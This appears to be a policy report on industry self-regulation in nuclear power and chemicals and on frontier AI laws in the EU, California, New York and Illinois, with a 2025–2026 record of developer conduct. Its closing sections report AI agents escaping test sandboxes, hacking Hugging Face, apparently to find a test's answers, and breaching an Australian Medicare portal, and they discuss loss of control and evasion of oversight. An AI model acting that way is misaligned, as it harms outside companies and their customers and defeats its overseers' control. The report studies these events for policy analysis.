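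It is very hard to say how much of this INPO caused. All the owners joined, so there is no group of plants without INPO to compare them with. The NRC also made many changes after the accident, including placing at least two resident inspectors at every site and requiring plants to report serious events immediately. In its fact sheet, the NRC credits its own reforms and does not mention INPO.

Earlier federal scrutiny may also have mattered. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors that spent 1 percent longer under review for an operating licence later had about 0.4 percent fewer reportable safety events per month. INPO's own Jeff Place says the companies' staff deserve most of the credit, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The companies would have had a reason to prevent shutdowns anyway, since a plant earns nothing when it isn't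 running.

The number of scrams is also an imperfect measure of safety, and INPO was among the first to worry about this. In September 1989 it complained that NRC staff were pressing plants to reduce the number of scrams, which 37 of 61 recent NRC plant assessments had mentioned. INPO feared that operators who thought every scram counted against them would hesitate to shut down a reactor when necessary. It pointed to several events since early 1988 in which operators had been slow to do so, but it could not show that NRC pressure was the reason.

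Taylor (1989), in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*, said that NRC staff believed they were not misusing the indicators, though they planned to clarify their guidance. INPO used the same indicators, but it raised them mainly with senior executives and did not publish the number of scrams that operators started by hand. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem is dangerous here because operators must be willing to make the measured number worse, and that willingness is not measured.

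### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the cooling water. The acid had been leaking for years, and neither the NRC's inspectors nor INPO's evaluators had stopped it.

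The NRC had asked owners of similar reactors to look for cracks in the lid by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy, which ran the plant, persuaded the NRC to let the reactor run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced this decision. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the lid and past inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million.

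Davis-Besse was partly a failure to comply with existing rules, but it also shows a limit of INPO's approach. Corrosion doesn't interrupt production until the metal gives way, so a plant can have few scrams and high output while a hole forms in its reactor lid. Inspections, however, cost money immediately. In 2003, INPO responded with special visits to check for this kind of leak and corrosion. Like IIHS with the passenger side, it extended its checks only after a gap was found.

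### Plants that had to compete

Most nuclear companies were regulated monopolies when they founded INPO. State officials set their prices to cover their costs, so a company could spend more on safety without losing customers, and could share what it had learned without helping a rival. If INPO worked only because of this, it would be a poor model for frontier AI.

From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Some officials feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors before and after the change with those that stayed under price regulation. Safety did not get worse at the competitive plants and may have improved. They had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement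 actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity, which might have been expected to lead to more accidents.

Hausman thinks both improvements came from better maintenance and management, so safety and output were complementary tasks here. A nuclear plant costs little to run once built, so its owner loses a lot of profit whenever it stops. Under the old system, customers often covered that loss.

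*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects perceived problems in the data and methods of earlier research and finds a much smaller reduction in unplanned emergency shutdowns. The reduction is not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 are excluded. This weakens the case that competition made plants safer, but it does not support the fear that competition made them less safe.

Hausman's explanation applies best to faults that shut a plant down, and much less to slow damage such as the corrosion at Davis-Besse. She could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. She warns that the results depend on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants, and might not hold for a plant near the end of its life.

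Competition in electricity isn't much like a race, either. A nuclear plant can sell nearly everything it generates, and it gains no lasting advantage by generating it a month before a rival. For an AI developer, some safety work probably resembles good maintenance, because customers dislike unreliable models. But delaying a release to look for a hidden danger is closer to shutting down a profitable reactor to look for cracks.

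### Responsible Care: a higher standard that nobody enforced

The chemical industry had a similar reason to police itself. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. *Voluntary Codes*, edited by Kernaghan Webb, quotes the head of Canada's chemical trade association, who feared that a mistake by even a paint company would leave all chemical companies "tarred by the same brush". Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers dangerous.

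In 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association made its Responsible Care programme a condition of membership. The programme's six codes covered more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check the assessments. By the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had not expelled anyone for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it often limits how far competitors may punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

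King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxic Release Inventory, which Gibson later used for air and water pollution. They followed 3,606 facilities at about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production.

Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but few companies joined or left in those years, so that comparison relied on few cases. It is safer to conclude that the programme did not speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

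The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members kept about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have protected companies from scrutiny and left campaigners to concentrate on non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

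An earlier study of the programme, Gunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), had identified weaknesses in it, including the temptation for companies to leave the effort to others. The association later tightened the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that the association had replaced the codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

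Nuclear and chemical companies both believed that they were hostages of each other, so that belief alone can't explain why the nuclear industry went beyond its rules. King and Lenox point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies, less competition and, in a phrase they take from Rees, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". With only two industries and at least three differences, nobody can tell which mattered most. King and Lenox also note that chemical companies shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing what people think instead of what its members do.

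### What takes a firm above the floor

Some firms exceed their legal duties without an industry body pushing them. In the early 2000s, Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton published a study of 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the US. Some mills kept pollution well below the legal limit so that one bad day would not put them in breach, or because they expected stricter limits. Others responded to neighbours who complained about the smell. Local pressure and managers' attitudes explained differences between mills better than differences in national law did. But the largest improvements over time came from expensive equipment, which mills had usually installed because regulators required it.

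Pressure from neighbours works when they can detect the harm, as with pollution they can smell. Where harm is rare or hidden, somebody with access and expertise has to look for it, and the firm has to lose something if it ignores what they find. INPO could do both with the help of insurers and the NRC, while Responsible Care could do neither in its first decade. The nuclear arrangement also depends on the NRC staying strong, and NEI, the industry's trade association, has proposed to "streamline" the NRC's oversight and inspections.

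Frontier AI has some of the features that helped INPO. There are few leading developers, much of the public distrusts them, and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all. Peer review would be harder because an engineer on loan from a rival would see trade secrets worth billions, though independent evaluators working inside AI companies avoid part of this problem. The race between developers is a bigger obstacle. A nuclear company that helped a badly run plant protected its own business and gave up almost nothing, but an AI developer that helped a careless rival might also help it win the race.

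## Frontier AI laws in the EU and US states: what they require and what they leave open

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could push nuclear companies past the legal minimum partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the power to close their plants. Congress has created no such regulator for frontier AI, and the White House relies on a voluntary accord that doesn't limit the speed of AI development. The binding rules come from the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. They require developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but let them decide how much risk to accept and how fast to develop AI.

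### Who the rules cover and when they apply

The EU AI Act puts safety duties on any company that has used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A Code of Practice explains how companies can meet those duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must show that it complies by other means and may face more requests for information.

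California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its threshold is ten times the EU's, at more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

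New York and Illinois copied much of California's law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but some Illinois duties, including audits, start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

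| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Duties since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁶; more duties for large ones | Mainly large developers, on California's pattern |
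| Risks named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same weapons; autonomous cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Close to California's | Catastrophic risks, on California's pattern |
| Main documents | Safety framework and model reports for the AI Office | Public framework; public report on each released model; confidential summaries on internal use | Similar, with a more detailed framework | Similar, plus a public summary of each audit |
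| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Reports required |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators for most new models | Developer describes how it uses third parties | No audit | Annual independent audit |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million per violation |

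The figure for the Illinois fine comes from Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local report published before the bill was signed. New York also requires large developers to register and share the cost of oversight. The fine for a missing or false registration is $1,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

The American fines are small. California's maximum is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and a month's delay could easily cost a company of that size more. The EU's maximum rises with turnover, so a developer with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million.

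Private lawsuits add little pressure. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits under their acts. California has no such express bar, and it lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

### Writing a safety framework and reaching a standard

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, what the developer does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, and SB 53 sets no thresholds of its own. A developer that rarely hires outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so in its framework.

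Once a developer publishes its framework, it has to follow it. Kodama and Chen point out that a developer can be fined for breaking a commitment in the framework. Earlier frameworks were purely voluntary.

It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises that outsiders will test every new model for six weeks, while another promises to "consider appropriate external input". If each then allows two weeks of testing, only the first has broken the law. It can legally avoid the problem next time by weakening the promise in its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, though bad publicity may discourage some companies from doing this.

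A duty of this kind does little about the race. In the two-developer example, the floor made both companies better off because each knew that the other had to meet it. Under SB 53, each company chooses its own level of safety, and a careful company cannot be sure that its rival will be as careful.

For a similar reason, SB 53 probably causes little substitution. A floor below 10 would have changed nothing in that example, because both developers already chose 10. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough. A law that requires roughly what leading developers already do gives them little reason to cut costs elsewhere. The greater danger is that they will do no more than the law requires.

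The EU Code comes closer to setting standards. Each signatory must at least protect its models against non-state thieves, insiders, and a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems. Independent evaluators must examine each new model unless it counts as about as safe as an earlier one, or safer, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. But many of its requirements use words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", which the AI Office and the companies could interpret differently. Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, though they must justify them and may proceed only if the model meets them.

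Of the three states, only Illinois requires annual independent audits of large developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the auditor must know frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and that the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The audit report must cover the developer's internal controls and any material departure from the law's framework requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

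An audit like this should catch a developer that promises six weeks of testing and delivers two. It can do much less about a developer that promises only two weeks, because the auditor checks whether the developer kept its own commitments and has no outside standard for how much testing is enough. The Kemeny Commission found the same weakness at Three Mile Island, where the training programme met the regulator's standards but those standards were shallow.

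### What developers still decide for themselves

SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both acknowledge that transparency rules are not enough. In nearly identical words, they state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The table shows how much each set of rules leaves to developers. California, New York and Illinois share a column because the other two states follow California closely.

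| Does the developer decide? | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable level of risk | Yes, but it must justify its criteria and keep to them | Yes | Yes |
| Speed of development | Yes, apart from time for outside evaluators | Yes | Yes |
| Effort on safety research | Mostly; teams that manage risk need adequate resources | Yes | Yes |
| Internal use | Largely, for models used only in research before release | Largely; it must plan for the risks and send the state summaries | Largely; the framework must cover the risks |
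| Handling of incidents during training | Partly; it must report certain harms, including theft of the model | Partly; it must report injuries and some deception by the model | Partly; New York wants faster reports |
| Harms below the catastrophic level | Partly; it must report a single death or serious damage to property | Mostly | Mostly |

None of the laws limits how fast a company can develop new models. The 20 days that the EU gives evaluators may delay a release slightly, but the developer can train its next model in the meantime. The laws also don't require research into why models misbehave or how to make them more reliable. A company could close its safety research team and still comply with SB 53, unless it had promised in its framework to keep one.

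SB 53 covers internal use in more detail. The framework must explain how the company manages risks from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight, and how it reviews those risks before using a model extensively inside the company. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists internal use among the subjects of an Illinois framework.

But a developer does not have to publish its report on a new model until it makes the model available to others. The state receives a summary of any assessment of internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, but these summaries are exempt from California's public records law. A company could therefore run its most capable model for months, and use it to build the next one, without telling the public that it exists.

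The EU rules may cover even less of this activity. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Code's security duties can apply earlier in development, but they cover theft and escape, not what a company does with the model internally.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers physical harm from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an AI agent hacked another company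 and did $900 million of damage, but hurt nobody and did not deceive its developer, the developer would probably not have to report it.

SB 53 may leave a smaller gap during training. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under a literal reading, a model that misbehaves halfway to that total is not yet a frontier model, although its developer already counts as a frontier developer.

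### California's new auditors and the November recommendations

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up certification for independent verification organisations, which can assess models for safety and recommend ways to reduce the risks they find. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes them, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

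On 18 September Newsom also issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) to speed up this work. The state must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete the first steps of the other law by 1 December 2027. The order attributed the urgency to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and to AI agents that had defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, sometimes for months before anyone noticed.

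The order also asked officials to study at least four changes to the law.

- Verification organisations would work inside developers' laboratories and carry out periodic audits.
- They would check the frameworks, reports and risk assessments that developers file.
- Frontier models would need an emergency "kill switch", which a verification organisation would test regularly.
- The definition of a reportable incident would include more cases in which developers lose control of a model.

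Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of a stricter AI bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The last item on the list suggests that the state doubted whether SB 53 covered the recent hacking incidents, since the order called for the new definition to include them.

The recommendations came out on 18 November 2026, two days after the deadline, and go further than the four items. The state, not the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers, and independent testers would verify safety throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on why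 competing developers may underinvest in safety, was one of four outside experts who advised on the report.

State standards would require developers to reach a level of safety, not just to have a framework. The cap is the closest any of these regimes comes to a common rule on speed, but its effect would depend heavily on its definition. If it applied only when no human is involved, a developer could have AI do nearly all of its research and avoid the cap by keeping a few people to approve each step. A cap on the computing power that AI agents may use for capability research would be harder to avoid, though somebody would have to measure that use.

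None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Newsom has urged Congress to adopt California's framework or at least use it as a minimum standard.

### When a rule binds only the company that adapts a model

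Many AI products involve a general developer, which trains a model, and a specialist company, which adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. If a safety standard binds only the specialist, the general developer may do less work on safety. Laufer and colleagues worked out when this makes the finished product less safe.

In the simplest version of the model, the general developer first builds an AI model with safety *g*, at a cost of *g*². The specialist then raises safety to a final level *f*, at a cost of (*f* − *g*)². The product earns revenue equal to *f*. Each company receives *f*/2 and pays its own costs.

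Without a rule, an extra unit of safety brings the specialist half a unit of revenue and costs it 2(*f* − *g*). The revenue and cost are equal when *f* − *g* = 0.25, so the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives. The general developer can predict this. An extra unit of *g* brings the general developer half a unit of revenue and costs it 2*g*, so it also contributes 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

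Suppose a law requires the finished product to have safety of at least 0.40, below the 0.50 it already had, and holds only the specialist responsible. If the general developer contributes nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.40. This costs the specialist 0.16 and brings in 0.20, leaving 0.04, which is still better than giving up the product. The general developer receives 0.20 without paying anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore contributes nothing, and safety falls to 0.40.

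The general developer gains from this whenever the floor is above 0.375, because half the floor is then more than 0.1875. Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 therefore reduce safety, while lower floors have no effect. Above 0.50, the specialist would lose money if it did all the work, so the general developer has to contribute enough to keep the specialist in the market.

| Rule | General developer's contribution | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
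|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| General developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| General developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues work through the first and last rows, and the other three follow from their formulas. In the last row, each company spends 0.25 and receives 0.50, so both earn more than they did without a rule, when each ignored the half of the extra revenue that went to its partner. Floors of 0.5 and 1 maximise their joint profit. An informal promise could not achieve these levels, because once the general developer had contributed 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25. A binding rule prevents the specialist from doing so.

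Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, equal or not, some weak floor on the specialist reduces safety, and that the range of harmful floors widens as the general developer's share grows. In their worked example, the floor is 0.49 and the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The general developer receives almost 88 percent of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit, while safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49.

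The result depends more on two other assumptions. The first is that buyers will pay for safety. If revenue did not rise with safety, neither company would provide any without a rule, and a floor on the specialist could not make things worse. The second is that the specialist can supply whatever safety the general developer leaves out, which in the example it can do at the same cost. That is plausible for filtering bad medical advice, but a specialist cannot prevent the theft of a model from the general developer's computers. If the specialist's costs were much higher, the general developer would have to contribute something to keep it in the market, although safety could still fall.

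The model also assumes that everyone obeys the rule and that there is only one general developer. If there were several, a specialist could switch to a supplier that did more of the safety work, which would probably weaken the effect. The model leaves out competition to release first.

A fuller version of the model lets the companies invest in performance as well as safety. If safety work makes performance cheaper to improve, setting floors for both companies leads each to do more than the law requires. If safety and performance compete strongly for resources and the floor binds only the general developer, that developer concentrates on safety and the specialist on performance. These results follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's distinction between complementary and competing tasks.

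The four frontier AI regimes largely avoid the harmful case because they apply to the general developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's law does not treat companies that only build on other developers' models as frontier developers. In the simple model, a floor on the general developer alone raises safety, but it leaves that developer worse off and the specialist better off.

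The comparison is limited because the model's floors are levels of safety that a company must reach, and the state laws set no such levels. It would apply more directly to California's proposed baseline standards. If California required little of general developers and relied on application builders to make the finished product safe, the general developers might leave more of the safety work to the builders.

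### The case for "trust but verify"

Defenders of SB 53 regard the missing standards as deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, argues that lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, but that harm may come first if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. It lets companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose why they think those practices work. Public officials then check the companies' claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined this approach.

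Cases from other industries give this argument some support. IIHS and the nuclear inspectors both extended their checks after they found a gap, and the Kemeny Commission warned that many detailed rules can narrow a company's attention to compliance. A detailed list of AI tests written in 2024 might have concentrated on dangerous chatbot answers and missed agents that hack outside systems. SB 53 instead requires developers to manage the risk of a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, which can cover escape methods nobody had thought of when the law passed.

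SB 53's whistleblower protection is similarly flexible. Staff who assess or manage risk can report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general even if their company has broken no rule. Under a provision like this, a Boeing engineer who knew about the ten-second test could have reported a danger without first finding a regulation the company had violated. New York's law has no such protection, as MultiState notes in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

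SB 53's "trust but verify" approach is weaker on verification than on trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group, objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law gives no one a routine right to inspect an AI laboratory. California also has no separate record of what happens inside AI companies against which to check their reports. In the case of nursing homes, researchers could show that self-reported figures left much out only because Medicare kept separate records.

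SB 53 also does not require developers to report near misses unless they fit its narrow definition of an incident, even though near misses are often the most useful warnings. Newsom's order cited public revelations about AI agents as the reason California needed stronger rules, and did not mention any report filed under SB 53. Because the reports are confidential, this does not prove that they were useless, but it is hard to credit them with the change in policy.

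SB 53 has done better as a first step. Within a year of its passage, New York and Illinois had adopted similar laws, and Illinois had added audits. By November 2026 California was considering standards of its own. *Trust but Verify* argues that California should go beyond SB 53 by strengthening independent evaluation, ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of the paper's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports.

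That office must publish anonymised annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027. Becerra has promised to act in January, so legislators may start writing the next law before they see the first summary.

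## What frontier AI developers did above and below the rules, 2025 to 2026

Until California publishes its first summary of AI incidents in 2027, news reports, a lawsuit and the companies' own statements give a partial record of how developers behaved before and after the rules took effect. Several of the clearest cuts to safety measures came before the EU duties began in August 2025 and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. If rules led developers to cut whatever the rules leave out, most cuts should have come after those dates. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also both held back their most advanced models, though no law required it.

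| When | What happened | What the rules required |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI gave testers days instead of months | Nothing yet |
| March to August 2025 | Google and xAI published safety reports late | Nothing yet; companies had made voluntary promises |
| April 2025 | OpenAI said it might loosen safeguards if a rival did | Nothing yet |
| *August 2025 to January 2026* | *EU duties began, then SB 53 took effect* | |
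| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped a promise to hold back unsafe models | SB 53 allows weaker promises |
| February 2026 | A watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework | SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks; OpenAI denied a breach |
| June 2026 | An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal | SB 53 has no duty to tell a foreign government |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents hacked another company | California said SB 53 did not require a report |
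| August and September 2026 | OpenAI paused training twice | No rule required a pause |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved a finished model | No rule set the standard it missed |
| October and November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators work inside the company | The EU Code requires outside evaluation, but not resident evaluators |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed training its next model | No rule required a delay |

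### Shorter tests and late reports in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that staff and outside testers had just days to assess OpenAI's newest models, compared with months previously. One person who tested GPT-4, an earlier model, said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

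Some developers published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework, then released Grok 4 in July and published the model's safety report in August. All three companies had signed voluntary commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them.

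Competition explains the cuts better than substitution does, because no law yet required any of this work. If the companies were preparing for the EU rules, they should have done more testing and reporting, since the EU was about to require both. SB 53 has since required a public report no later than a new frontier model's release, so a delay like Google's would now probably be illegal, but the law sets no minimum length for tests.

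The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, asks outside experts to grade developers for its *AI Safety Index*. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C, while Anthropic stayed at C+ and xAI and Meta stayed at D. The changes are small, and the December grades came out just before SB 53 took effect, so they don't measure the law's results.

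### Safety promises that depend on competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and its safeguards would have to remain more protective than the other developer's. Even with these conditions, the clause partly ties OpenAI's safeguards to those of its least careful competitor. If every developer had such a clause, one company weakening its safeguards could lead the others to weaken theirs.

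Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could show that its safeguards were adequate. Billy Perrigo reported in Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that the company had replaced this with a more limited commitment to delay development if it was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead. The new policy also added regular public reports on risk.

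Anthropic dropped the promise less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Its stated reason was competition, and OpenAI had followed similar reasoning ten months earlier, when no such law was in force, so the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic had decided to do only what the law required. SB 53 might have given developers another reason to promise less, since they can now be fined for breaking a published commitment, but nothing public shows that this influenced Anthropic.

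In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the California and EU rules. It kept its older Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Separating the two may help preserve ambitious promises, because lawyers have less reason to weaken a document that regulators don't enforce. But the promises above the legal minimum may then be the hardest to enforce.

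### AI agents that got out during testing

The most serious known failures of 2026 happened during research, before the public could use the models. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities, as its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

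About 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to the lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

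In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had got out of their test environments and reached real systems. An outside testing partner had failed to isolate the tests properly. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic warned them.

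Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California did not consider the Hugging Face attack serious enough to trigger the reporting duty in SB 53, its new AI safety law. When the attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older, general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, broke its internal policies and put rapid development ahead of safety.

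The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. A company spokesperson said that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The suit seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation of the unfair competition law. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But the court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

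These incidents show neglect of safety measures that the law barely covers, but they would show substitution only if OpenAI had weakened its test environments, or cancelled improvements to them, to pay for something that SB 53 required. The complaint blames the rush to develop new models, not the cost of compliance. The test environments may not have got worse, since more capable agents can escape from an environment that held earlier ones. The crash tests on the passenger side of small SUVs were ambiguous in the same way.

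### Pauses and a shelved model at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. It stopped its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

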